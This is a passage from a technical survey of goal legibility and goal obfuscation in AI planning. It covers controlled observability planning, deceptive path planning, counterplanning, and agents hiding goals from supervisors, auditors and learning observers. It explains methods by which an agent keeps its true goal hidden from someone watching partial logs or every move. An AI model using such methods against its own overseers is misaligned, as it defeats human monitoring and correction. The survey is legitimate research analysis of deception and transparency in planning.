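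In the foraging task, two agents had to pick up six food items on a grid, and they had to lift each item together. Faria and colleagues ran 250 simulations per type of leader on each of seven grid sizes, from 5 by 5 to 20 by 20, with the same starting positions for both types. Teams with a legible leader needed significantly fewer steps on five of the seven sizes. On the other two, the difference was about one step (38 against 39 on the 5 by 5 grid and 54 against 55 on the 8 by 8 grid).

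The follower also worked out the next item sooner, by half a step to one step per item on grids up to 8 by 8 and by roughly 8 to 17 steps on the larger ones. Faria and colleagues report this as significant on every grid, but their p-value for the smallest is 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Larger grids probably help because the leader has more room to keep away from the wrong items.

In the pursuit task, two hunters had to catch seven prey that fled from them. On a 10 by 10 grid, teams with a legible leader took about 90 steps, compared with 113 for teams without one. On the larger grids, both kinds of team took about the same time, roughly 135 steps at 15 by 15 and 315 at 20 by 20. On the 15 by 15 grid, followers of a legible leader still recognised the next prey sooner, but this no longer made the hunt faster. Faria and colleagues suggest that a leader who uses moves to signal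 gives the prey time to cluster, and they propose switching to efficient behaviour when that happens.

These results are good evidence that legible behaviour can be worth the lost efficiency when a partner has to act on the inferred goal. They are weaker evidence that this holds for human partners, because the follower reasons much as the leader's reward assumes.

### What a supervisor needs to know

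A supervisor who wants to know what an agent is trying to do needs legible behaviour. Predictability won't help her, because both the definition that counts continuations and the one that uses bets assume she already knows the goal. In the corridor example, she could predict the agent's next ten steps and still not know which office to warn.

An observer who wants to know what the robot will do next needs predictable behaviour. Someone carrying a tray past the robot needs to know whether it is about to turn, but may not care where it is going. Legibility only partly helps her predict the next move. After one step left on the grid, the goal is almost certainly L, but the next move is up in four of the five remaining plans and left again in the fifth.

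Her choice also depends on how far ahead she has to see. An observer could predict single actions correctly even if the agent never reached its goal, so a supervisor who must intervene in time needs to foresee the whole remaining route or the goal. Chakraborti and colleagues warn that predictable behaviour on its own can harm a human collaborator. They cite a 2015 study by Dragan and colleagues in which legible robot motion was preferable to predictable motion when people worked alongside the robot.

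## Showing or hiding a goal when the observer sees only part

Most of the planners described so far assume that the observer sees every action, but a supervisor with a few cameras or an incomplete log sees only some of them. These gaps make it harder for an agent to show its goal, though they can also let it hide the goal permanently. The agent can't do that on the fully visible grid, because anyone who sees it arrive at door L knows where it was going.

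In *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati treat showing and hiding a goal as two versions of one problem, which they call controlled observability planning. Sreedharan and colleagues illustrate it with a port whose supervisor learns when a crate is loaded onto a ship or new cargo arrives, but not which crates are involved. In a simplified version, the port starts with only a red crate. If the port's agent loads the ship and then takes in new cargo, the supervisor can work out that the red crate is on board. If it takes in the cargo first, she can't tell which crate it loaded. Both plans have the same cost and leave the port in the same state.

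### The observation function and the belief

A controlled observability problem has four parts, ⟨D, 𝒢, Ω, O⟩:

- D is the planning domain, meaning the facts, the actions and the start state.
- 𝒢 is the set of n candidate goals, including the true one.
- Ω is the set of observations the observer can receive.
- O is the observation function. It assigns one observation to each pair of an action and the state the action leads to, and many pairs can share an observation.

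The observer knows all four parts but not which goal is the true one. In this framework, a belief is the set of states the observer considers possible, with no probabilities attached. When an observation o arrives, the observer updates the belief b like this:

```
new b = { s′ : some action a, possible in some state s of b, leads to s′, and O(a, s′) = o }
```

Suppose the observer of the grid can tell whether the agent moved vertically or horizontally, but not in which direction. The agent walks left twice and then up four times. After the first move it could be at (−1,0) or (1,0), and after the second at (−2,0), (0,0) or (2,0). Each vertical move then increases the number of possible cells by three. After the last move there are fifteen, in columns −2, 0 and 2, and they include both doors.

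The update ignores costs, so the fifteen cells include (−2,−4), four rows below the start, although no agent heading for either door would go there. The observers in earlier sections expected the actor to be reasonably efficient, but this observer rules out only what is impossible.

### Ambiguous and legible plans

A candidate goal remains possible if at least one state in the final belief satisfies it. The framework defines two kinds of plan by counting these goals:

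- A k-ambiguous plan reaches the true goal and leaves at least k candidate goals possible.
- A j-legible plan reaches the true goal and leaves at most j candidate goals possible.

Both k and j lie between 1 and n. (The 2018 paper prints these bounds the wrong way round, as 1 ≥ k ≥ n. Sreedharan and colleagues print them correctly.)

When the observer sees only "vertical" or "horizontal", swapping left and right in any plan for door L gives a plan for door R that looks the same. Every plan for door L is therefore 2-ambiguous, and no plan can be 1-legible.

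A different observer might receive one signal for a move up or right and another for a move down or left. Every plan for L produces two more of the first signal than of the second, while every plan for R produces six more, so every plan for L is 1-legible. An observer who sees everything has only one state in its belief, so on the grid every plan for L is also 1-legible and none is 2-ambiguous. The observation function affects what the actor can achieve at least as much as the actor's own choices do.

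A k-ambiguous plan gives less protection against an observer who considers costs. Suppose we add a door at (2,2), and the agent again walks left twice and up four times in front of the observer who can't tell directions apart. The new door counts as possible, because an agent could have reached it by going right twice, up three times and down once. But that route takes six moves, while the shortest route to the door takes four. Under the likelihood that Dragan and colleagues used for robot arms, the observer would consider this door only about a seventh as likely as L or R.

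### Only the final belief counts

The framework is offline, so the observer receives all the observations after the actor has finished, and a j-legible plan doesn't have to reveal anything early. For the observer with the "up or right" and "down or left" signals, going left first and going up first lead to the same final belief. Both plans are 1-legible, and the framework doesn't rank one above the other. In transparent planning, where the reward is an average over every step, the left-first plan scored −0.086 and the up-first plan −0.525.

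One of the framework's examples fits the step-by-step approach better. A robot can assemble either a chair, from a seat, a back and legs, or a table, from a surface and legs. The observer sees what kind of part the robot is holding. Kulkarni and her co-authors suggest that a robot building a chair should start with the seat or the back, because a table has legs too. This is good advice if someone is watching the robot work, but the order doesn't affect whether the plan is j-legible, because the observer will eventually learn about the seat and the back.

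The offline setting suits an auditor who reads the log afterwards, but not a teammate who needs to get out of the way while the agent is acting.

Order can still matter offline if it changes what later observations mean. In the port, for example, the actor needs to load the red crate while it is still the only one.

### Searching for a plan

The planner uses greedy best-first search over pairs of the actor's real state and the observer's belief, always continuing from the pair that seems closest to a solution. The search stops when the real state satisfies the true goal and the belief satisfies the required condition on the other goals.

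Ordinary planners save time by discarding any new route to a state they have already reached. Here that can discard the solution, because two routes to the same state can leave the observer with different beliefs. In the port example, a search that had already reached the final state by taking in cargo first would discard the route that loads the red crate first, although only that route is legible.

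The full algorithm avoids this with a counter, Δ. On the first pass Δ is 1, and the search compares only real states. On the second pass it compares the real state together with one other state from the belief, then two others, and so on up to the number of states in the problem. If a solution exists, one of these passes will find it. The implementation used in the experiments stopped after the first pass, so it isn't guaranteed to find a solution even if one exists.

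To estimate how close an option is to a solution, the planner builds a plan graph. This structure lists in layers which facts could be true after one round of actions, after two rounds, and so on. The distance to a goal is the number of the first layer in which all its facts appear and no two of them rule each other out. The planner combines these distances in two ways:

- For an ambiguous plan, it adds the distance from the real state to the true goal and the distance from the belief to the hardest of k − 1 chosen decoys. If it finds no plan with these decoys, it tries another combination.
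- For a legible plan, it adds the distance from the real state to the true goal and the distance from the belief to j − 1 rival goals that may remain possible. It then subtracts the distance from the belief to the other n − j goals, so that the search moves away from them.

The actor can also have pretend actions, which change nothing but produce the observation of a real action. They make hiding a goal easier.

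### A tower of four blocks

A small published example shows how the estimates can mislead the search. Block B is on C, C is on A, and A is on D. The true goal is A on B, and the other candidate goals are B on C and D on C. The observer sees whether the robot unstacks, puts down, picks up or stacks a block, but not which block.

An ordinary planner takes the tower apart and stacks A on B, which takes six actions. The observer can follow the dismantling exactly, because only one block can come off at each step. At the end, the observer knows only that A is on B, on C or back on D. Only A on B satisfies a candidate goal, so this plan is already 1-legible.

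When asked for a 3-ambiguous plan, the planner returned the same six actions followed by six more, in which the robot lifts C and D and puts them down again before stacking C on D. The observer then can't exclude any of the three goals. Two extra actions would have been enough. If the robot had picked up C and stacked it on D straight away, the observer could not have ruled out that D had gone onto C instead, or that A was back on D and B had gone onto C.

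When asked for a plan that was at most 2-legible, the planner returned eight actions, which put B on C and then A on B. This plan is longer than the ordinary plan and less legible, because it leaves two goals possible. The planner probably returned it because the estimate rewards approaching the j − 1 rival goals, although the definition only allows those goals to remain possible.

Another published plan, listed as 3-ambiguous for an observer who can also identify the block in the robot's hand, doesn't meet that target. The plan never lifts D, so the observer knows that D isn't on C.

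### How hard the problem is

Deciding whether a suitable plan exists in this framework is provably EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory exponential in the size of the input.

The proof that exponential memory is enough relies on the number of possible beliefs, which are sets of states. With |F| facts there are up to 2^|F| states, and therefore up to 2^(2^|F|) beliefs. A plan that returns to the same situation contains a loop that the actor could leave out, so no plan needs to be longer than this. A program can therefore guess the plan one action at a time in exponential memory, storing only the current belief and the number of steps so far. By Savitch's theorem (1970), a program that doesn't guess also needs only exponential memory.

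The proof that the problem is at least this hard starts from blind planning, which was already known to be EXPSPACE-complete. A blind planner must find actions that reach the goal without knowing its exact start state or sensing anything. The proof treats this planner's uncertainty as an observer's belief.

The second half of the proof seems to have a gap. A blind planner needs every possible state to satisfy the goal, but the proof as printed requires only one to do so. Legibility, unlike ambiguity, can express the stronger requirement, because a j-legible plan must ensure that no possible state satisfies certain rival goals. A program could find a k-ambiguous plan by moving k imaginary agents at once, one towards each goal, and choosing actions that always look the same to the observer. Latest-split uses two agents in a similar way. Keeping track of k states takes only polynomial memory,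 so hiding a goal is probably easier than the theorem implies.

### Observers who know the planner

So far the observer has reasoned only from the observations. An adversary who also has a copy of the planner can run it for each candidate goal and check which one produces the same observations. Suppose the planner always returns the up-first plan for L and the right-first plan for R. An observer who can't tell up from down or left from right sees four vertical moves followed by two horizontal ones in the first plan, and two horizontal moves followed by four vertical ones in the second. Both plans are 2-ambiguous, but an adversary with the planner can still identify the goal from the order of the moves.

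Sreedharan and colleagues describe a safer method. The actor draws a random set of k candidate goals that includes the true one, then draws one goal from this set and plans for it. It then carries out a different plan that reaches the true goal but produces the same observations. On the grid, if the actor draws R but its true goal is L, it goes left twice and then up four times, which looks the same to the adversary as the right-first plan for R. The adversary can discover that the planner ran with R as its input, but not whether R is the true goal.

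They show that even an adversary with unlimited computing power then identifies the true goal with probability at most 1/k, provided the goals are independent. The bound also requires the goals to be equally likely beforehand. If nine in ten agents use door R, an adversary who guesses R will usually be right, however well the agents hide.

### Hiding the route when the goal is known

The observer may know the goal and want to know how the actor is getting there. Plan obfuscation hides the actor's steps, and plan legibility reveals them. Both consider all the plans to the goal that would have produced the same observations. Plan obfuscation uses an ℓ-diverse plan, for which there are at least ℓ such plans, any two of them at least a distance d apart. Plan legibility uses an m-similar plan, for which there are at least m, no two of them more than d apart.

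The framework offers three distances. The simplest compares the sets of actions in two plans:

```
distance = 1 − (number of actions in both plans) / (number of actions in either plan)
```

The others compare the sequences of states, or the links in which one action makes a fact true that the next action needs.

On the grid, suppose the observer knows that the agent wants L but can only count its moves. After six moves, the agent could have followed any of the fifteen shortest plans. The most similar plans differ by a single corner. Two such plans share four of the eight distinct moves between them, so their distance is 0.5. The left-first and up-first plans share no moves, so their distance is 1. Any of the fifteen plans is therefore 15-diverse for d = 0.5.

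A plan can hide the goal even when the goal is all the observer needs to work out the route. An observer who sees only whether each move is vertical or horizontal can't tell whether the goal is L or R. But once she knows it is L, she can reconstruct every move of a shortest plan, because both horizontal moves must have been to the left and all four vertical moves upwards. Oddly, this plan isn't m-similar, even though knowing the goal makes its route clear, because the definition requires m to be at least 2.

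Sreedharan and colleagues compare plan legibility to predictability but note that a predictable actor lets the observer foresee its next steps, whereas a plan-legible actor only lets her reconstruct its steps afterwards.

### Tests and a cooking robot

Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati tested the planner on 35 small problems from three domains. In block stacking, the observer saw what kind of action was taken but not the blocks. In a storage domain, she couldn't tell lifting from dropping or one movement inside a store from another. In the gripper domain, where a robot carries objects between rooms, she saw what kind of action was taken but not the robot's location. The planner had 30 minutes per problem. Plan length was measured as the number of observations a plan produces.

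| Domain | Problems | Ambiguous plans: time | Ambiguous plans: length | Legible plans: time | Legible plans: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block stacking | 15 | 32 s | 9.3 | 204 s | 6.9 |
| Storage | 10 | 38 s | 7.8 | 14 s | 5.3 |
| Gripper | 10 | 56 s | 6.9 | 383 s | 6.8 |

Ambiguous plans had to leave five goals possible, and legible plans at most three out of five. If the ambiguous plans also had five candidate goals, as seems likely, they had to hide the goal completely, while the legible plans only had to rule out two candidates. The ambiguous plans were longer, which the researchers attribute to "time-wasting" actions, though in the gripper domain the difference is barely a tenth of an action. The researchers don't report the lengths of ordinary plans, so the table doesn't show how many actions hiding or showing a goal adds.

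The planner found no legible plan for three of the block-stacking problems and one of the gripper problems. The researchers describe these as unsolvable, but they ran only the first pass of the search, so the planner may have missed solutions to some of them.

Plans that hid or revealed the route took longer to compute on average in most cases, up to 593 seconds for diverse gripper plans when distance was measured by comparing links between actions. Two of the ten storage problems had no solution of either kind.

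In a demonstration, a Fetch robot added sugar to a cup while a person tried to work out whether it was adding sugar or salt. To hide the ingredient, the robot asked the person to stir, which distracted them, and then took sugar from an unlabelled container. To show the ingredient, it asked the person to pass the labelled sugar, which drew their attention to what it was doing. In the planner's model, an inattentive person notices only that the robot has picked up some ingredient, while an attentive one notices which. The observation function depends on the state as well as the action, so the actor can change how much the observer will see later.

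The demonstration showed that a real robot can carry out such plans, but the researchers report no measurements of what the person believed. The legible version is also a poor example of communicating through actions, because asking for the sugar already reveals what the robot will use.

### A friend and an enemy watching together

An actor may have to inform one observer and mislead another with the same actions. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) compares this to a footballer who fools an opponent while signalling to a teammate. It extends the framework to a cooperative observer, C, and an adversarial one, X, who have different observation functions, both known to the actor. If the two observers saw the same things, they would always hold the same belief, and the actor couldn't inform one without informing the other.

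In the paper's example, a truck delivers two of four packages. Two are at factory A and two at factory B, so there are six possible pairs. Observer X can't tell the packages apart, but observer C can tell which factory each one came from. If the truck takes both packages from A, C knows which pair it is carrying, while X still considers all six possible. If it takes one from each factory, C is left with four possible pairs.

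They score a plan by its goal difference:

```
GD = (goals possible for X − goals possible for C) / (n − 1)
```

The first plan scores (6 − 1)/5 = 1, the maximum, and the second scores (6 − 4)/5 = 0.4. The truck can pick the first plan only if it doesn't matter which packages it delivers. If it needs one from each factory, its best possible score is 0.4.

The two imperfect observers of the grid make a similar pair. One can't tell left from right or up from down. The other can tell only whether a move is in the group "up or right" or the group "down or left". If the first is X and the second is C, every plan for L or R has a goal difference of 1. Kulkarni and colleagues used these two observation functions in their grid experiments.

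They solve the problem in two ways. The first is an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns are whole numbers, here all 0 or 1. The variables represent whether the actor takes a given action at a given step, whether it is in a given state, whether each observer considers that state possible, and whether each goal remains possible for each observer at the end. Constraints make these variables follow the rules of the domain and the belief update. The solver maximises the number of goals possible for X minus the number possible for C, which gives the best plan with a fixed number of steps.

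One of the printed constraints is too weak. It forces a goal's variable to be 1 if some possible state satisfies the goal, but doesn't force it to be 0 otherwise. A solver could therefore set the variable to 1 for goals that X had ruled out, and so treat a plan as more confusing to X than it is. This doesn't affect the reported scores, which come from counting the goals in the observers' beliefs, but it could affect which plans a solver chooses.

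The second method extends the earlier search to track the beliefs of both X and C. It looks for a plan that leaves X with at least k possible goals and C with at most j. If all the goals are equally likely, X then identifies the true goal with probability at most 1/k, and C does so with probability at least 1/j. The goal difference is at least (k − j)/(n − 1).

On three small domains with 30 problems each, the integer program achieved the highest goal difference and the search came second. An ordinary planner that ignored the observers did worst but was the fastest. The search was faster than the integer program and found shorter plans.

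The integer program needs a variable for every state at every step, and it didn't run on the three larger domains (block stacking and two delivery domains, Logistics and Driverlog). The search solved 83 of the 90 problems there within 20 minutes each. With five candidate goals and both k and j set to 3, its average goal difference was 0.26 in block stacking, 0.24 in Logistics and 0.36 in Driverlog, so X was left with only about one to one and a half more possible goals than C.

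The search did better than the earlier planners that only hide or only reveal a goal. This is unsurprising, because the search's bounds rule out any plan with a goal difference below 0, while the earlier planners did not account for the second observer. C had an advantage from the start, since X saw only the kind of action, while C also learned something about the objects, for example that the robot had stacked either block a or block b. Kulkarni and colleagues justify this by assuming that an actor would give its ally tools for interpreting its actions.

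### Private plans and sensor placement

Research on hiding goals under partial observation also grew out of goal recognition design, which measures how long an agent can act before its goal becomes clear. *Privacy Preserving Plans in Partially Observable Environments* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2016) considers sensors that may be noisy, so the same action can produce different observations. An agent keeps its goal private by following a path that could lead to several goals. According to Kulkarni and her co-authors, the agent picks the candidate goal whose path stays indistinguishable from the path to its real goal for longest, so the plan hides the real goal only for part of the way. By contrast, a k-ambiguous plan keeps at least k goals possible to the end.

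The owner of a building wants to recognize an agent's goal. In *Goal Recognition Design with Non-Observable Actions* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2016), some actions are invisible, and the owner can place sensors to detect them. An invisible action produces no signal, so the observer can't tell it from a pause. In the controlled observability framework, by contrast, every action normally produces some observation, so the observer can at least count the steps.

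In one example, a truck starts at location 1 with packages O1 and O2, and O3 is at location 2. The first goal is to take O1 to location 2 and the other two packages to location 3. The second is to take O1 to location 3 and O3 to location 1. If the observer sees everything, the wcd is 1, because both goals begin with loading O1 and the next action reveals which goal the agent has. If a roof hides all loading and unloading, the observer sees only the truck drive from location 1 to 2 and on to 3, which fits both goals. The wcd rises to 8, the length of the plan for the first goal, so an agent can complete that plan without revealing its goal. A sensor on O2 brings the wcd back to 1, because only the first goal involves loading O2.

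Removing actions would not help here without making one of the goals harder to reach. Letting the observer see an action leaves every plan available. Keren and colleagues prove that hiding an action can only add to the goals that fit what the observer has seen, so exposing one never makes the observer worse off.

The worst-case distinctiveness (wcd) is computed with two imaginary agents, as in latest-split, but one agent may now also take invisible actions alone before the two separate. How long an agent can hide its goal can depend on which goal it has. In the truck example, an agent with the second goal can hide it for only five actions, because driving back to location 1 reveals the goal.

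In their experiments, they made a random share of the actions invisible and then allowed up to four changes, each of which removed an action or exposed one. The table shows the average wcd:

| Domain | All actions visible | 20% invisible | Up to 4 removals | Up to 4 sensors | Up to 4 of either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | 10.36 | 11.10 | 11.10 | 10.91 | 10.91 |
| IPC-Grid+ | 3.45 | 3.84 | 2.92 | 3.35 | 2.60 |
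| Block words | 2.06 | 2.82 | 2.45 | 2.67 | 2.15 |
| Logistics | 3.71 | 4.10 | 3.80 | 3.67 | 3.47 |

Hiding a fifth of the actions at random raised the wcd only modestly, because the actions that remained visible usually revealed the goal soon afterwards. The logistics figures are less reliable, because the program finished only 60% of those problems with every action visible and 20% with a fifth of the actions hidden. Sensors alone did better than removals in two domains and worse in the other two. Allowing both did at least as well in all four domains, because the program could still choose four changes of the same kind.

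Hiding particular actions raised wcd more. In a set of logistics problems where all loading and unloading was invisible, as in the truck example, the average rose from 3.77 to 4.87. Four sensors reduced it to 3.9, four removals to 3.8, and a mixture of the two to 3.34, which is lower than when the observer could see everything.

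## Hiding the goal from an observer who sees every action

An agent can hide its goal from an observer who sees every move if those moves fit more than one goal. Researchers distinguish two ways to do this, using terms from a general theory of deception. Dissimulation keeps the true goal from standing out, and simulation makes a false goal look more likely than the true one.

In the two-door grid, an agent that wants door L can dissimulate by going up four times, which hides its goal for four of its six moves without lengthening the route. It can simulate by going right twice, which raises the probability of R to 0.97 under the soft rule. It is then eight moves from L, so the whole route takes ten moves instead of six.

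### What a delay is worth

An observer who sees every action learns the agent's goal when the agent reaches it, so hiding the goal helps only if the observer could have used that information earlier.

Counterplanning is the main case in which it could. In the model of Pozanco and colleagues, one agent pursues a goal and another, the preventer, tries to stop it. The preventer uses goal recognition to narrow the candidate goals, then looks for a landmark that all the remaining goals share and removes it while the opponent still needs it. The opponent then cannot reach its goal unless it can restore the landmark. The fugitive in their example must call a partner from a phone booth before she boards, so the police can stop her by tapping the booths in time.

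On the grid, suppose a guard on the far side of the doors needs four moves to reach either one and lock it. If the agent first steps left, the guard knows its goal is L while the agent still has five moves to go, so the guard gets there first. If the agent first goes up four times, the guard learns the goal only after the fifth move, when the agent needs one more.

In an earlier version of counterplanning, the preventer waited until it had inferred the goal. Pozanco and colleagues have it move before then towards a centroid, a state with the lowest average distance to the candidate goals, and report that this stops opponents more often. The guard would walk to a point midway between the doors, two moves from each, but would still arrive one move too late against the agent that goes up first.

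A guard that can't wait has to guess which door the agent is heading for, and against that agent it will guess right half the time. Taking two steps to the right would add four moves to the agent's path, but it would send the guard to the wrong door.

MacNally and colleagues doubted that hiding a goal means much if the observer is entirely passive. They seem to be right on a fully visible grid, because an observer who never acts ends up knowing the same thing whichever route the agent takes. Their objection is weaker under partial observation, because a goal that stays hidden permanently is safe from anything the observer might do later.

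Most planners that hide goals assume a passive observer. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) criticizes earlier work on deceptive routes for this assumption and considers an observer who can interfere with the agent's surroundings. Masters and Sardina's *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017) already had this gap. It motivates its method with a convoy taking a VIP to one of five places while an enemy waits to send an assassin to the right one, but the observer in its model only forms beliefs about the agent's goal.

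### How far a route can stay hidden

Masters and Sardina call a step truthful if the observer then gives the true goal a higher probability than every other candidate. Any other step is deceptive, including one that leaves the true goal tied for most likely. The last deceptive point is the last such step on a route. From the next step until the agent arrives, the observer considers the true goal the most likely.

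They measure how late this point comes by the agent's progress, which is the shortest distance from the start to the goal minus the shortest distance from the point to the goal. Counting steps instead would favour an agent that circles door R many times without getting closer to L.

Their observer uses a simplified form of the soft rule. For each goal g, it compares the cost of reaching g from the agent's current position, n, with the cost from the start:

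```
costdif(g, n) = c(n, g) − c(start, g)
```

The goal with the lowest difference is the most probable. The moves already made cost the same whichever goal the agent has, so this simplified rule ranks the goals in the same order as the soft rule, and the ranking depends only on where the agent is. Masters and Sardina note an exception, which they consider unrealistic, for goals whose optimal routes all contain the observed moves. The door M straight ahead is such a goal. After one step up, the soft rule ranks M first, while the simplified rule leaves all three doors tied.

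This rule makes it possible to calculate how close to its goal an agent can get before the goal shows. Let a be the distance from the start to the true goal, b the distance from the start to another candidate, and c the distance between the two goals. A point between them at distance β from the true goal is at distance c − β from the other. The two goals tie where β − a = (c − β) − b, which gives

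```
β = (c + a − b) / 2
```

For doors L and R, β is (4 + 6 − 6)/2 = 2. The two doors tie at (0,4), and no route to L, however long, can stay deceptive any closer to L. With more candidate goals, the smallest β sets the limit. A third door at (−4,4) would reduce the limit to 0 because L lies on a shortest route to that door, so the agent could hide its goal until it stopped walking.

Going up first reaches the limit with no extra moves. A ten-move route that visits door R and then follows the top row to L reaches it too. On that route the observer is wrong or undecided for eight moves instead of four, but the last two moves are just as revealing as on the shorter route. Masters and Sardina also point out that a person would recognize the deception earlier, because an agent that reaches R and keeps walking evidently wants something else.

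They tested four ways of planning a deceptive route:

- Decoy first: take the shortest route to the other goal with the smallest β, then go to the true goal.
- Tie point: take the shortest route to the point where the two goals tie, then go to the true goal.
- Leaning: do the same, but increase the estimated distance from any cell that is closer to the true goal than to the decoy, so that the search prefers cells on the decoy's side.
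- Pruned: do the same, but discard every truthful cell during the search.

The test used 50 problems on maps from computer games, with three extra goals placed at random in each. A recogniser using the soft rule checked each route at several points before the route came within the limiting distance of the goal. The table shows the percentage of routes that were deceptive at each point.

| Route | Average cost | 10% of the way | 50% | 90% | 99% |
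|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 215.9 | 78 | 40 | 22 | 12 |
| Decoy first | 375.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Tie point | 245.2 | 92 | 76 | 62 | 74 |
| Leaning | 245.6 | 90 | 72 | 68 | 70 |
| Pruned | 248.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The pruned search scores perfectly because it discards the cells that the test would catch. To deceive the observer completely up to the limit, the pruned search made routes 15% longer than the shortest ones, while visiting the decoy made them 74% longer. The pruned search took about a thousand times as long to compute as the decoy route, though Masters and Sardina expect that calculating the probabilities for the whole map in advance would close most of the gap. They don't report how much of each route lay inside the limit, where the agent can't hide its goal.

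### Hiding goals in other planning problems

*Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning* (Price, Pereira and colleagues, 2023) tried similar ideas on block stacking, parcel delivery, and grids with keys and locked cells. Each of its twelve methods sends the agent somewhere else before it pursues its goal optimally. Some use landmarks, for example by first achieving the other goal that shares the most landmarks with the true one. Others send the agent to a centroid, or to a minimum covering state, where the farthest candidate goal is as near as possible. With two doors, the covering state is (0,4), so the agent takes the route that goes up first.

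Price and colleagues disagree with Masters and Sardina about what deception is. Price and colleagues count an ambiguous action as truthful, because an observer who thinks the agent wants L or R is correct. They call an action deceptive only if no optimal plan from the current state to the true goal starts with it. By this definition, going up first involves no deception. On the ten-move route through R, only the two steps to the right are deceptive, because every later move is on a shortest route to L from where the agent then is.

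They score a plan by dividing the share of its actions that are deceptive by the share of its cost that exceeds the optimum. The route through R scores 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. On an open grid, all other detours also score 0.5, because wasted steps there always come in pairs. Their reported averages for grid navigation fit this pattern. Each is taken over ten problems and is a multiple of 0.05 between 0 and 0.5, as it would be if every problem scored either 0 or 0.5. If so, the average shows only how often a method left the optimal route.

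They also ran two recognisers on the plans, goal mirroring and a version of it that uses landmarks. The table gives the average plan cost and the share of the plan during which the landmark version did not rank the true goal first. Each domain had ten problems with three candidate goals.

| Plan | Grid: cost | Grid: hidden | Blocks: cost | Blocks: hidden | Delivery: cost | Delivery: hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
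| Optimal | 6.8 | 0.31 | 8.0 | 0.33 | 13.7 | 0.40 |
| Nearest other goal first | 14.0 | 0.83 | 17.7 | 0.79 | 21.3 | 0.91 |
| Goal with most similar landmarks first | 15.6 | 0.85 | 21.9 | 0.79 | 22.3 | 0.91 |
| Covering state of the true goal and the goal nearest the start | 8.2 | 0.75 | 12.0 | 0.41 | 16.0 | 0.54 |

On the grid, the covering state gave by far the best trade-off between plan cost and hiding the goal. It raised plan cost by 21% and hid the goal for three quarters of the plan, while visiting another goal first doubled the cost and hid the goal only a little longer. But the covering state's deception score on the grid was only 0.10, the lowest of any method that ever left the optimal route. In block stacking, it raised plan cost by half and hid the goal hardly any longer than an optimal plan did. Simulation worked in all three domains, but its plans had a high cost in each.

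The choice of recogniser also matters. Plain goal mirroring failed to rank the true goal first during 72% of the optimal plans on the grid, even though the agent was not trying to hide its goal.

### An observer who knows the method

Masters and Sardina assume a naive observer, who doesn't expect the agent to deceive her. Suppose instead that she knows the agent always visits the wrong door first. Then she can infer from one step to the right that it wants L, so the agent makes four extra moves without hiding its goal. Going up first still hides the goal at first, even if she knows the agent's strategy. If the agent goes up four times whichever door it wants, she learns nothing about its goal until the fifth move.

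Bernardini, Fagnani and Franco (2020), in *An Optimization Approach to Robust Goal Obfuscation*, plan for an observer of this kind. Their planner chooses a set of routes together, with at least one to every destination, and assumes that the observer may know the set. An agent picks at random among the routes to its own destination. A route reveals its destination at the first step where every route in the set that matches it so far leads to the same destination. The distance still to go at that step is the disclosing distance. The smaller the largest disclosing distance in the set, the better the set hides its goals.

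The disclosing distance is 1 for the two routes that go up first and 9 for two routes that each visit the wrong door first. Each set is also measured by its largest ratio of route length to the shortest distance to the destination, which is 1 for the first set and 10/6, or about 1.67, for the second. Bernardini and colleagues' program can find the set with the lowest ratio that keeps the disclosing distance below a chosen limit, or the smallest disclosing distance for a given ratio. However long the routes are, the disclosing distance can't go below a minimum that depends on the distance between the closest pair of destinations. For L and R, the minimum is 1.

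They prove that an optimal set needs only two patterns. The first is dissimulation, in which two destinations that are close together protect each other because the routes to them stay together until just before the end. The second is simulation, which uses such a pair to protect an isolated destination. Some agents bound for the pair must actually walk towards the isolated destination first and turn away when they are near it, so that an agent walking towards it may still be going elsewhere.

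In an example on a 10 by 10 grid with four destinations, they compare such a jointly chosen set of routes with routes chosen separately for each destination to maximise how long an agent can act without revealing it. Both sets have the same cost limit. Once the observer has learned the routes, an agent bound for the isolated destination d4 reveals its goal immediately with the separately chosen routes, but can hide it for four steps with the jointly chosen ones.

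The guarantee limits which destinations the observer can rule out, but not how likely she thinks each remaining one is. In this example, another destination is isolated too, so each member of the close pair seems to need three routes, only one of which approaches d4. If all four destinations are equally likely, the probability that an agent walking towards d4 wants to reach it is then 0.6.

The calculation is fast enough for large maps. With 12 destinations, it took under 4 minutes on average on a 200 by 200 grid and about 6 minutes on a street map of Denver. As Bernardini and colleagues relaxed the limit on the disclosing distance, the travel needed to hide the goal dropped sharply near certain values rather than steadily. At those values, routes could start to separate at a place that took less travel to reach.

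### An observer who learns

An observer who sees enough of an agent's routes does not need to know them in advance. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had an agent cross the same map 400 times while a neural network, first trained on honest routes, tried to predict its destination. On each run, the network saw between 40% and 60% of the route and gave a probability for each of five destinations. It then learned from the whole route and the true destination. The maps were grids of 49 by 49 and 100 by 100 cells with large obstacles, and the researchers repeated each experiment 100 times.

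Earlier methods started well but got steadily worse at fooling the observer network. One that keeps the goal ambiguous worked at first because the network had seen few deceptive routes, but its routes hardly changed and the network learned to recognise them. An agent that adjusted after every run did not keep up with the network either, because it was always adapting to the observer it had just faced.

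Cao and colleagues' agent also adjusts after every run. After every second run, it changes the starting point of these adjustments as well, based on how the observer's predictions have been changing. Throughout the 400 runs, it kept the observer's probability for the true goal lower than every other method did, though its routes were slightly longer. When the starting point changed after every run instead, the agent did about as badly as one that never changed it.

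They also tested the agents against pirates who headed for the destination the observer thought most likely. Every method lost more agents to the pirates as the observer gained experience, but the new method's losses rose more slowly. The experiments gave the agent a large advantage by showing it the observer's probabilities after each run, which a real adversary would have no reason to share.

### Whether hiding mirrors revealing

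MacNally and colleagues write that they manipulate beliefs as Masters and Sardina do, "but with the exact opposite intent". The comparison holds for a single run against a fixed observer. Transparent planning, whose target is certainty about L, prefers the route that goes left first to the one that goes up first. If the target changes to equal belief in both doors, and the recogniser and scoring formula stay the same, the order reverses. Going up first then scores −0.18 and going left first scores −0.62.

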